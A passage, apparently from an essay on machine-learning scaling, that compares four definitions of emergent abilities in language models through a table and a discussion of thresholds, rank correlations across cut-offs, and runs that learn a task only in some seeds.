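| Surprise | Emergent for observers who forecast badly | Depends on the forecast | Not emergent | A single run is unpredictable; the share may not be |
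| Smooth | Too narrow to judge alone | Too narrow to judge alone | Slow emergence, if other tasks improve too | Gradual on average, at most |
| Monogenic | Probably not emergent | Emergent | Not emergent | Emergent in the runs that learn it, if it needs one quantum |
| Operational | Emerges at 175 billion parameters | Emerges if the loss falls below 0.69 | Emerges between 0.5 and 1.5 billion | Emerges in some runs only |

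Most of the disagreements in the table are about definitions rather than facts. On the knowledge test, the threshold and operational verdicts are both correct, because one depends on where the scores start and the other on when they pass 50%. But the monogenic verdict on addition depends on a factual question, whether the models learn to carry separately from the rest of the sum. Kangaslahti and colleagues' small model seems to have done so, but nobody has shown this for GPT-3.

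The operational account gives the most definite answers, but they can change with the rule used. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which nine models learned their tasks. The mean rank correlation was 0.86 with a cut-off of 50%, 0.79 with a cut-off of 80% that a model had to hold for three checkpoints, and 0.53 with a cut-off of half of each model's own best score.

The task that only some seeds learn is a problem for every account. Wei and colleagues write of "smaller models" and "larger models" as if all models of one size were alike. One could repair their definition by calling an ability emergent if almost no runs have it at small scales and almost all do at large ones. In the invented example above, the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90% over a 32-fold increase in size, which is a threshold only if one accepts a range that wide. The monogenic account is harder to repair.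 If models learn quanta in order of usefulness, two runs of the same size on the same data should learn the same quanta, but in these experiments they often did not.
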